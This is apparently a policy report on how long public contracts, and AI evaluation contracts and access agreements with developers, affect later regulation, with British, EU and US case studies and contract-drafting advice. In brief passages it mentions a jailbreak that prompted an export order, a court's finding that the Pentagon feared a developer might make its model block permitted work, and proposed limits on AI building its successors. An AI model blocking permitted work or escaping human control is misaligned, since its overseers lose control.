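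Traffic kept growing, and Riverside County sued the company and Caltrans, the state transport department, over the clause's legality. By December 2002 the two counties had $1.6 billion of improvements on hold until the clause was removed, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). A Riverside ballot measure also made $498 million for the freeway conditional on the clause's removal.

The Orange County Transportation Authority (OCTA) agreed in April 2002 to buy the toll road for $207.5 million "in order to eliminate the non-compete restrictions", in the words of the US Department of Transportation. That September, Governor Gray Davis signed the state law needed for the purchase, and the sale closed on 3 January 2003, according to RCTC's *2026 SR-91 Implementation Plan* (2026). Caltrans then added a fifth free lane in each direction.

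SR 91 is far better evidence of constraint than an empty school. Officials could point to the clause and the projects it was delaying, they said they were paying to remove it, and the work followed. The restriction ended after about seven years instead of 35. The purchase price overstates the cost of removing the restriction, because the authority also got a working toll road and planned to keep collecting tolls until it had repaid the debt from the purchase.

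California had promised not to compete with the company, rather than to pay it a fixed sum. A ministry would be making the same kind of promise if it agreed not to fund a second evaluator, or not to set up its own inspectorate during the contract. Even in a tiny contract, such a clause could block a policy of much greater value.

### How ministers left the probation contracts early

Probation officers supervise people serving sentences in the community and people released from prison. In the mid-2010s, the government moved the supervision of lower-risk offenders in England and Wales to 21 private companies, called community rehabilitation companies, while a public body, the National Probation Service, kept the higher-risk cases. Eight providers ran the companies under contracts worth £3.7 billion over their lifetime, according to the National Audit Office's *Transforming Rehabilitation* (2016).

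The companies' income depended partly on how many cases they handled and how many offenders committed new crimes. They got much less work than expected. When they bid, they forecast a total profit of £269 million, but by March 2018 they were forecasting a loss of £294 million (National Audit Office, *Transforming Rehabilitation*, 2019). The Ministry of Justice increased its payments to keep the services stable, but the companies still missed their targets. In July 2018 the justice secretary acknowledged that the service was falling short and announced that the contracts would end in December 2020, 14 months early, according to the National Audit Office.

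The watchdog put the extra cost at £467 million or more. Of this, £296 million was payments to the companies under changed terms. The ministry would presumably have paid much of that even if it had let the contracts run. The remaining cost, at least £171 million, came from leaving early and was a little under 5% of the contracts' original value.

The ministry could end the contracts early for several reasons. The companies mostly supplied staff, so it had no hospital or prison to buy from them and no construction debt to repay. It had tied much of the payment to the amount of work, so the companies had no guaranteed income to claim for the lost months. They were also losing money, which gave them less reason to fight for the full term. The National Probation Service was already supervising about 40% of the caseload. Ministers planned to replace the contracts with other private ones, then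 changed their minds, and the public service took over the companies' supervision work in June 2021.

Two of these advantages came from the contracts' failure or from luck, so a government shouldn't count on them. A profitable supplier would have had more to lose and might have demanded more. The public service was the more dependable advantage because it gave ministers staff, offices and experience to build on. An AI ministry that had bought all its testing from outside would lack these.

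### How often long contracts change

These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often long contracts remain unchanged. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004) covers more than 1,000 concessions in Latin America and the Caribbean from 1985 to 2000. A concession gives a company the right to run a service, such as a port or a water system, for a fixed period. Guasch counted a contract as renegotiated if the two sides made a significant change that it hadn't provided for, such as to prices, investment or length, so scheduled price reviews didn't count.

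| Sector | Share renegotiated | Operator asked | Government asked | Both asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 30% | 61% | 26% | 13% |
| Transport | 54.7% | 57% | 27% | 16% |
| Water and sanitation | 74.4% | 66% | 24% | 10% |

The contracts typically ran for 15 to 30 years, but when the parties renegotiated one, they did so after only 2.2 years on average. Later research found broadly similar patterns. The Global Infrastructure Hub's *Renegotiation data* counted 48 renegotiations among 146 projects worldwide, or 33%, and the Hub's *Summary data analysis* puts the share at 45% by the tenth year. In Chile, the parties had renegotiated 47 of 50 concessions by 2006, according to the book chapter *Renegotiations* (2014).

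Long contracts are therefore less rigid than their terms suggest, but the changes mostly helped the operators. In Guasch's sample, 62% of renegotiations raised prices and 19% lowered them, while 69% delayed the operator's required investments. Governments asked for changes when their priorities shifted, an election was near, or they were unhappy with the operator's progress. If government requests led to 26% of the renegotiations, they changed roughly 8% of all the contracts in the sample. The data don't show how many other governments wanted a change but didn't ask.

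Competition between suppliers seems to have made renegotiation much less common. The parties renegotiated only 9.7% of electricity concessions, and Guasch thinks this is partly because governments usually had other suppliers. An operator that threatened to leave could get little out of a government that could replace it, which fits the theory of hold-up. Competition for the original contract didn't have the same effect. Outside telecommunications, the parties reopened 46% of contracts awarded by competitive bidding but only 8% of those negotiated directly with one company. Guasch's explanation is that a company negotiating alone gets such good terms at the start that it has little reason to ask for better ones later.

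Having a regulator also seems to make renegotiation less likely. The parties renegotiated 17% of concessions where a regulatory body existed and 61% where none did. Countries and sectors with regulators may also write better contracts, in which case the comparison overstates the benefit somewhat. But *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, a statistical study of 307 water and transport projects in five countries, also finds that having a regulator matters, including for renegotiations that governments start. That is a reason for a government to build its own testing office before it signs a long evaluation contract.

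### What the guarantees bought

Defenders of long contracts argue that guaranteed money pays for things governments otherwise neglect, and maintenance is their best example. The National Audit Office found that PFI hospitals spent more on maintenance because their contracts set standards that managers couldn't easily lower. Other hospitals had no such protection. Health trusts reported that their backlog of critical repairs had grown by more than half in a single year, to £2.3 billion, while the Treasury let the health service move over £1 billion from investment to daily running costs over two years. When fire safety defects appeared in some PFI hospitals, the companies responsible for the buildings had to fix them.

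*The Facts about Public Private Partnerships and PFI*, published by AIIP, an association of investors, makes much the same case and says that PFI buildings are far better maintained than other public buildings. AIIP has an obvious interest, but departments surveyed by the National Audit Office tended to agree that maintenance standards were higher under PFI. Most of the departments that compared construction costs also thought PFI made those costs more certain.

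None of this required private finance. A government could ring-fence a maintenance budget or sign a long maintenance contract for a building it had paid for itself, and a fixed-price contract can limit overruns. PFI also cost more. Charges for one group of PF2 schools came to around 40% more than the cost of building them with government borrowing. In *Government's use of private finance for infrastructure*, a UK parliamentary committee blames poorly drafted contracts, badly priced risks and other mistakes, and says the Treasury's wish to keep debt off the government's books drove many of the decisions. The National Audit Office, in *Lessons for public infrastructure investment using private finance*, still expects private money to help with future projects if governments learn from these problems.

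The California toll lanes had a simpler defence, which was that the state couldn't afford to build them. Guasch says that most Latin American concessions improved efficiency and service, despite all the renegotiation.

The same contract terms that stop a hospital manager from skipping repairs also make a council keep paying for an empty school. This could help AI oversight, because a government that wanted less testing would find it harder to stop evaluations if its predecessor had signed a five-year contract for them. Lock-in harms regulation only if the later government wants something better than what the earlier one bought.

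### How far the comparison applies to AI evaluation

The contracts differ greatly in length and in what the supplier had to build.

| Contract | Length | What the supplier built | Who else could do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFI | Usually 25–30 years | A building, mostly with borrowed money | Hard to replace during the term |
| Chicago meters | 75 years | Little, but it paid $1.157 billion up front | The city, which ran them before |
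| SR 91 toll lanes | 35 years | The toll lanes | A public agency, after buying the franchise |
| Probation | About seven years | Little | A public service already doing similar work |
| AISI contracts, winter 2024–25 | Under six months | Little that AISI would have to buy | Several suppliers, but few in biology |
| AI Office, first lot | Three years | Tests that stay private to the Commission | A few specialist groups |

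The older contracts look much worse than anything governments have signed for AI testing because they were longer. The British Treasury doesn't normally let departments sign contracts for more than seven years, but PFI was an exception. The known evaluation contracts are all shorter than seven years. Even if the Commission had promised to pay for its first lot in full, changing its mind after one year would cost it about €1.2 million.

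But AI also changes much faster than the demand for school places. At the four-month doubling time that AISI estimated, frontier models' cyber capabilities would double nine times during a three-year contract. A test that was difficult when the contract began could be worthless well before it ended. A contract's length is therefore a poor guide to how restrictive it is. A three-year guarantee for one test might become as outdated as a 25-year guarantee for a school. A contract for skilled staff's time would stay useful for longer, because they can write new tests.

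The cases differ more clearly in their physical assets. PFI contracts are expensive to end mainly because lenders financed the construction and want their money back. Most evaluators rent computers and employ researchers, so ending their contracts should be more like ending the probation contracts, and probably cheaper. A purpose-built biology laboratory would be closer to a PFI hospital. Reserved computing is somewhere between the two, since the machines have other uses but a long guarantee could leave the state paying for outdated chips.

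AI compares less well on the number of suppliers, because biology testers are scarce and only the developer can supply an unreleased model. The electricity companies Guasch studied had rivals, so the water concessions, which had the highest rate of renegotiation, may be a better guide to bargaining with a developer.

Evaluators also have different incentives from most of these contractors. A wider freeway took customers from the toll road, but a law that requires more testing usually brings an evaluator more work. An evaluator would have a reason to resist the law mainly if it moved the work to a public inspectorate or to auditors whom developers hire. A developer that sold testing services to the state would be much more like the toll company, since a strict law could reduce its income from its models.

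The comparison fails almost completely for access agreements and political ties. None of these disputes arose because a government wanted to regulate the contractor's main business. They show how money and restrictive clauses can affect a later decision, but not how a minister behaves when a regulated company can withhold something the state needs. Orange County's transport authority could solve its problem by buying the toll road for $207.5 million, but a government that depended on a frontier developer for access couldn't realistically buy the developer.

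## Whether regulation stalled where governments had agreements with developers

If agreements with developers hold back regulation, governments that sign them should end up with fewer rules than governments that don't. The record since 2023 roughly fits this. The European Union had no testing agreements with developers when it passed the AI Act, while Britain and the US federal government have signed several and passed no comparable law. But both governments also had reasons to avoid legislation that were unrelated to model access, some of which predated the agreements.

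| Year | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Negotiators agree the AI Act (December) | White paper rules out a new law for now (March); AISI opens (November) | Biden orders developers to report safety tests (October) |
| 2024 | Act enters into force (August) | Labour promises binding rules (June and July) | First access agreements (August); California's governor vetoes SB 1047 (September) |
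| 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin (August); AI Office seeks evaluators | Three memoranda with developers; no bill | Trump revokes Biden's order (January); California and New York pass laws |
| 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties (August) | Still no frontier AI bill by the end of November | New access agreements (May); Executive Order 14409 (June); Illinois passes a law |

### Europe passed its law first

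The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before any government had an office for testing frontier models. Rules for general-purpose models were added during the negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that developers should follow codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European companies such as Mistral. Negotiators mostly rejected this when they agreed the Act the following month. The AI Office's tender for help with enforcement came later, so it can't have discouraged lawmakers from passing the Act. Developers can evidently get governments to argue for weaker rules without a contract or an access agreement.

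### Britain promised a bill and didn't introduce one

Britain's Conservative government decided against AI legislation in its March 2023 white paper, which left AI to existing regulators. AISI didn't open until eight months later, so the government had no access to developers' models to lose. Labour's 2024 manifesto then promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's legislative plans, repeated the promise in vaguer terms. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the law would make developers' voluntary testing commitments binding. AISI was already testing models by then, so its access didn't stop ministers from promising a law, and it may have helped them decide what the law should say.

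No UK bill followed. AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for Andy Burnham when he became prime minister in July 2026, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* That October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

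On 12 October Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The government was considering changing a cyber security bill already in Parliament, possibly to cover how organisations report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, replied that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She added that the reporting duty might fall only on the operators of essential services, who would be the victims of an incident.

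AISI had just resumed testing the latest models, following work with developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Nothing public links the cautious plans to this renewed access, though a sceptic could see them as a concession made to regain it. Ministers had already gone two years without introducing a bill while AISI's access was secure.

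By 30 November Burnham had become much more worried. He told a committee of MPs that AI systems might soon build their successors with little or no human involvement. He had just received a letter about the risks from the AI Security Institute (2026), and a cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails that he wants other countries to agree to, including checks by independent experts on how developers manage risk. For now he has only asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. AISI depends on developers for access, but it sent a letter that an agency they had captured would be unlikely to send, and that letter apparently helped push the prime minister towards stricter rules.

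### Washington kept testing voluntary while states legislated

The United States briefly had a mandatory federal rule. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed access agreements by then, but these can't explain the decision, because the Republican platform had already promised the repeal when it was published, a month before the companies signed.

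Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, made a larger system of voluntary testing official policy. It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to select those partners.

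Under section 3(c), agencies can't treat that part of the order as authority to require a licence, permit or preclearance for new models. This limits the agencies, but it doesn't bind Congress or stop a president from issuing a different order. Under another clause, no one has a right to enforce the order against the government, so a developer that joined the scheme would have almost no basis for a claim if testing became compulsory.

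The order's opening section explains the lack of mandates by the administration's refusal "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", a reason unrelated to access. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Trump had been due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. That pressure didn't come through the testing agreements either.

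A voluntary scheme can also make a compulsory one easier to set up. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the order builds significant institutions, including the classified benchmarks and the review window before release. If Congress later wanted mandatory tests, it could start with these.

Meanwhile, California passed SB 53 in 2025, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. Republicans in Congress had tried to block such laws by including a ban on state AI regulation in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it.

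### Did officials give access or contracts as a reason?

There seems to be no public record of a minister saying that a law would end Britain's access to models, or of an official document citing an evaluation contract as a reason to delay legislation. This is only moderately reassuring, because advice to ministers is usually confidential.

A weaker link appears in the British government's February 2024 response to the consultation on its white paper. Ministers said they would consider legislation only if existing legal powers couldn't deal with the risks and they weren't confident that voluntary measures would work. Under that test, every successful voluntary evaluation weakens the case for a law. This can happen even if nobody fears a lawsuit or the loss of a partner, because the agreement makes a law look less urgent. That can be reasonable, since a voluntary scheme that works is better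 than an unnecessary law. But the test should also favour a law when voluntary measures fail, and by September 2026, when AISI had to go without Mythos 5.1, a government applying it would have had a good reason to legislate.

California's legislature was passing SB 1047, an AI safety bill, when NIST announced its first access agreements in August 2024. OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the agreements and wrote that it was important for testing to happen at the national level. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, partly because it wanted the federal government to set such rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. His veto message mentioned the federal institute's work, but his main objection was that the bill applied to large models whether or not people used them for anything risky. SB 53, which he signed a year later, lacked the outside audits that SB 1047 had required.

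The federal agreements gave opponents of SB 1047 an extra argument, though they probably didn't need it, because much of the industry and several prominent members of Congress were already against the bill.

### Other explanations for the missing British bill

American pressure is the best-supported explanation for the delay. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the new Trump administration. The bill was expected to require companies to hand over their models for AISI to test, and ministers worried that this would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Their concern was about investment rather than access to models, though the two are hard to separate when the same few companies provide both.

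Growth policy also gave the government a reason to delay regulation. In January 2025 it published a plan to attract data centres and spread AI through public services, and the memoranda it signed that year were mostly about those aims. Parliamentary time was also short. A separate data bill spent months passing back and forth between the two Houses over AI and copyright, after which Kyle planned a broader AI bill for a later session. Britain has also had three prime ministers since AISI opened, and Burnham took office with other priorities.

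Three cases are too few to separate these explanations from the effect of the agreements. Governments choose whether to sign agreements, and one that dislikes regulation will prefer them to a law. Nobody can observe what Britain would have done without AISI. Unlike the United States, the EU also has few frontier developers of its own to protect.

American states are a slightly better comparison because they face the same companies as the federal government. But Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their laws, while Republicans controlled Washington. Party politics explains the difference at least as well as access agreements do. Congress may soon provide a better test. Sweeping Democratic victories in the November midterms have made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond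 our control'*. If Congress passed mandatory testing while the voluntary agreements were still in effect, it would be hard to argue that the agreements had prevented regulation.

### The government acted against its own partners

Anthropic had an access agreement with CAISI in June 2026, when CAISI's parent department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The agreement gave Anthropic little protection and apparently little warning. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order came in a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. Amazon had reportedly found the disputed jailbreak that led to the order, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order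 an escalation in the use of export controls in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The Commerce Department lifted the ban after Anthropic "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to a letter quoted in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Neither side explained what had changed technically. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government was therefore approving individual models within a month of an order that authorised no preclearance.

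These events are strong evidence that an access agreement doesn't stop a government from acting against a developer. They are weaker evidence that such agreements don't delay legislation, because an emergency order needs no vote or published standard, and this one lasted less than three weeks.

In September 2026 an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. California has also sued OpenAI. Neither the FTC nor California relies on CAISI's agreements, so neither had access that it could lose by acting. These cases are some evidence that a partnership with one agency doesn't restrain the others, but they don't show how an agency that depends on access would behave.

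### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Pentagon both used a contract as leverage in their dispute, though the contract concerned military use rather than evaluation. They signed the $200 million deal in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was in effect trying to regulate the Pentagon through a contract, although limits like these would normally come from legislators.

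When the talks failed in early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It could then remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use Claude in defence work. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got different results.

In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of the company for criticising the government. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing permitted work (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic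 A Supply Chain Risk*). These judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but said the law concerns what a supplier does, whatever its motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, the law doesn't cover a contractor that is honest about its restrictions (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it was considering further review. The ruling doesn't bar the rest of the federal government from using Anthropic's products.

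The Pentagon was willing to give up Claude rather than accept Anthropic's terms, so it can't have depended heavily on the company. Suppliers may be more vulnerable, because a designation that reaches every defence contractor can cost a company much more than the original contract. An evaluator that depends on government contracts might hesitate to publish results that embarrass its customer, and a developer might soften what it says about regulation. Lin's ruling gives suppliers some protection against retaliation, but under the appeals court's decision an agency could still exclude a critic if it can also cite a plausible security concern.

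### A developer that asked for mandatory tests

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly asked for mandatory testing since at least November 2024. One would expect developers to oppose it if they had traded access for lighter rules. "I think we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory," he said in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024), just after the American and British institutes published voluntary tests of one of his company's models. He argued that nothing verified whether companies followed their own safety policies.

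His proposals have since become more detailed. In June 2026 he said the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory tests (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). Anthropic's draft framework would require large developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. It also includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that developers couldn't choose a lenient one (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). That would address the main weakness of the Gujarat audits and of Illinois's law.

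On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to submit to testing and auditing.
- Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside the companies.
- Speed limits would prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds its successors without human involvement.
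- The pace of frontier development would depend on progress in safety.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would run the mandatory tests. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mostly be a floor that states can exceed, and that compliance shouldn't protect a company from liability. California's SB 813, by contrast, includes a legal defence for companies that comply.

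Anthropic says it backed the laws in California, New York and Illinois, all of which passed. Supporting a federal law commits a company to little when Congress is unlikely to pass one, but by late November a federal law had become a real possibility. The company's voluntary steps are more modest than its proposals. Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, and Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on itself. A company may reasonably refuse a delay that its rivals can avoid, which is a common argument for legislation.

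Anthropic's position shows that a developer can cooperate with voluntary testing and still want a law, but not every developer shares that position. OpenAI, for instance, complied with the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 while saying that such oversight "should not become the long-term default".

### Capture by developers, and government power over them

Some critics consider Amodei's proposals a form of regulatory capture. Capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, often through weak rules, but strict rules can also help large companies if smaller ones can't afford to comply. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, makes this argument in *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), on a partisan website. He thinks that rules designed only for companies with large legal teams would let incumbents write the rules and keep rivals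 out. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that Anthropic's advocacy attracts accusations of regulatory capture.

This objection is weaker if a law covers only the few companies that train the largest models, because most start-ups would never have to comply. It is stronger for a company trying to join that group, particularly if existing developers help design the tests.

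thezvi worries more about weak rules. He supports mandatory testing and audits but doubts that they will have teeth, since the leading developers already test their models and already use outside testers. He also says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping its own separate policy. If a developer can meet the law with a document that doesn't guide its real decisions, the law won't change much.

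Staff moves between policy and industry add to the suspicion. One person who helped write *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and another has moved to the California agency that receives incident reports under SB 53. A member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI. *Trust but Verify* recommends letting companies design their own risk management while government bodies verify the results. This is defensible when companies hold most of the expertise, but it relies on the verifiers being independent.

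Other critics worry more about the government than about the companies. Le Pogam also complains that Amodei's plan says nothing about who would control the officials with the power to stop a model. Altman said in June that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 because the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and because there are no published criteria for choosing trusted partners. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models independently, while cleared agencies keep the final decision.

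A government can be too lenient with an industry and still treat one company arbitrarily. In 2026 the Trump administration rejected mandatory testing, then sent a letter that took two of Anthropic's models off the market without explaining why. A testing law with published standards and a right of appeal could have restricted developers more than the voluntary agreements did and given Anthropic a better way to challenge the letter.

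## Contract terms that keep later regulation open

Good drafting can remove most of the legal liability that might discourage a later law, and some of the dependence on suppliers. It can't do much about political closeness, and nearly every useful term has a drawback for the buyer. No government seems to have published a standard contract for buying AI evaluations. The nearest official sources are an American memorandum and a set of European model clauses, both about buying AI systems, and British rules that cover public contracts of almost any kind.

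### American, European and British rules

In the United States, the White House budget office sets the rules for what federal agencies put in AI contracts. Its director issued them in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-22. The memorandum covers purchases that agencies advertised from about the end of September 2025, and extensions of older contracts after that date. It was apparently still in force in July 2026, when an analyst added it to an OECD policy database (*OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)*, 2026), and there is no public sign of a repeal since.

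M-25-22 excludes the intelligence agencies, AI for national security systems, and agencies' work on general methods for testing AI. Much of CAISI's work falls under that last exclusion. An agency that buys evaluations can copy the memorandum's terms, but often won't have to.

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are optional, and the Commission calls them a working document that doesn't reflect its official position. A buyer attaches them to a main contract. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Commission updates model contractual clauses for AI procurement* explains that they leave matters such as acceptance of the work and liability to that contract. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update "really minor" and complains that the official commentary gives buyers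 little help in fitting the clauses into a full contract.

Britain's Procurement Act 2023 is binding, but it mostly regulates how public bodies award, change and end contracts. The wording comes from other sources, such as the government's standard contracts. The guidance to the government's *Model Services Contract* (2025) recommends using it for complex services worth more than about £20 million, and simpler standard contracts for services worth less. AISI's known evaluation contracts are all worth far less than £20 million.

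| Term | American M-25-22 | EU model clauses | British law and model contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a contract without fault | Not covered | Not covered | Model contract covers it; the Act implies a right only on narrow grounds |
| Change in law | Not covered | Not covered | Model contract covers it; the Act limits changes to signed contracts |
| Exclusivity and minimum spending | Agencies can favour bidders that demand neither | Not covered | Left to the contract |
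| Ownership | Agency gets rights to code and models made under the contract | Buyer owns data sets made under the contract | Left to the contract |
| Disclosure | Agency may share the vendor's test methods and results internally | Buyer may publish the conclusions of its audits | Buyer publishes notices of awards, changes and terminations |
| Conflicts of interest | Not covered | Not covered | The Act covers conflicts in awarding the contract |
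| Checks on the supplier | Regular testing on data the vendor can't see | Yearly audit, and another after a major change | Model contract includes audit rights |
| Taking the work back | Knowledge transfer and portable data | Handover of data, with an optional duty to pass on risk information | Model contract covers exit and transition |

The American and European documents don't cover termination or change in law, the two terms that matter most for legal liability. They are strongest on preventing dependence, because they were written out of concern about public bodies that couldn't switch software vendors.

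Governments often don't use such terms even when they are available. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyses AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and finds that 77% of the provisions are boilerplate. Only 5.3% deal with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. Some of the contracts last a decade or more. States also often adopt a contract another state negotiated, which saves time but spreads any bad term to every state that joins.

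### Leaving early, and what it adds to the price

Short contracts limit the money a government has already committed when it considers a new law. AISI has used very short ones, such as a £293,151 award for cyber evaluation and related advice that ran for 12 weeks, from February to April 2024, and is listed on the British procurement site Contracts Finder (2024). However, short contracts require the buyer to run new competitions more often and give the supplier little reason to invest.

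A longer contract can include break points, dates when the buyer can leave or has to decide whether to continue. Who makes that decision matters. AISI's 2024 tender for chemistry and biology evaluations offered a six-month extension only if both sides approved, according to Find a Tender. That protects the government from an unwanted extension, but it also lets the supplier refuse to continue, or ask for more money, when AISI might have no other supplier. An option that only the buyer can use avoids this problem, though bidders will want to fix the price in advance.

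Termination for convenience lets the government end a contract between break points, and a cap on compensation lets a later minister know the most that could cost. American agencies get the right to terminate for convenience from a standard clause. British departments mostly have to write it in, because the right to terminate implied by the Procurement Act 2023 doesn't cover a change of policy. The provisions on *Terminating public contracts* prevent any contract from overriding the implied right, but they require the department to let the supplier respond before using it, and to publish a notice within 30 days of any termination. The Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance* (2024) notes that the grounds for termination are usually in the contract itself.

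One published contract gives some idea of what AISI's parent department, DSIT, normally agrees to. *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2025) is DSIT's order for RAND Europe's study of AI risks to infrastructure. It excludes all the supplier's own terms, includes a schedule on exit, and adds the government's standard Core Terms, which generally let a buyer end an order without giving a reason. DSIT bought the study through the same purchasing system as several of AISI's evaluations, so the contracts for those evaluations probably have similar terms, although the study isn't model testing.

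Making a contract easy to leave costs the most when the supplier has to build something. Suppose an evaluator must spend £3 million on a secure laboratory for a three-year contract and recovers £1 million a year from its fees. If the ministry can leave after the first year without paying anything more, and bidders think there is a 30% chance it will, the expected loss is £600,000 (30% of the £2 million not yet recovered). A sensible bidder would add at least that much to its price.

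The contract could instead make the ministry repay the unrecovered cost if it leaves. The expected cost is still £600,000, but a minister who wants to leave after one year would have to pay £2 million. The higher price is therefore better for later regulation, because the government that signs the contract pays for the freedom to leave. However, a small nonprofit may not be able to risk losing £2 million at any price. In that case, the ministry could buy the laboratory and lend it to whoever holds the contract.

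### When the law changes during a contract

A change-in-law clause addresses legal liability directly. In the version that best protects the state, the supplier gets no compensation for general safety rules, such as a licence that every evaluator needs or a duty on every developer to accept testing. The state pays only for extra work it orders because of the new rules. Bidders will charge something for this risk, but probably not much, because stricter rules usually bring evaluators more work.

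The core terms of Britain's Model Services Contract come close to this. The supplier can't raise its charges because of a general change in the law. It can ask for higher charges after a change that is specific to the department's business, but only if it couldn't reasonably have foreseen the effect. A law that moved frontier testing from DSIT to an inspectorate might count as specific. DSIT could prevent a dispute by naming the expected legislation in the contract, so that the supplier couldn't claim it was unforeseeable.

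Naming the law in the contract also makes it harder to amend the contract in response to that law. Under section 74 of the *Procurement Act 2023*, the two sides can't freely change a signed contract even if they agree. The government's *Guidance* (2024) on modifications lists ten permitted grounds, and a change that fits none of them needs a new tender. One ground covers circumstances the buyer couldn't reasonably have foreseen, but it isn't available for a law that the contract mentions.

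The Act also allows a contract to be changed when a risk the buyer knew about materialises. The tender notice must have identified the risk and warned that the contract might need to change, and the change can't add more than 50% to the contract's value. The guidance gives the example of new cyber threats that force a supplier to alter its software, which is quite similar to a new model ability that makes old tests inadequate. But this ground doesn't apply if either party caused the risk to materialise. If DSIT's minister made the new rule, a rival supplier could argue that the department had done so.

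The safest ground for changing a contract is that the tender notice and the contract both clearly provide for the change. This ground has no percentage limit, as long as the overall nature of the contract stays the same. Under the known-risk ground, a £2 million contract could add at most £1 million of extra tests, but it could grow by more if it included an option to buy whatever evaluations a new law required. A clear option is even more useful for AISI, because its main purchasing system seems to predate the Act and its orders probably still fall under older regulations with fewer exceptions.

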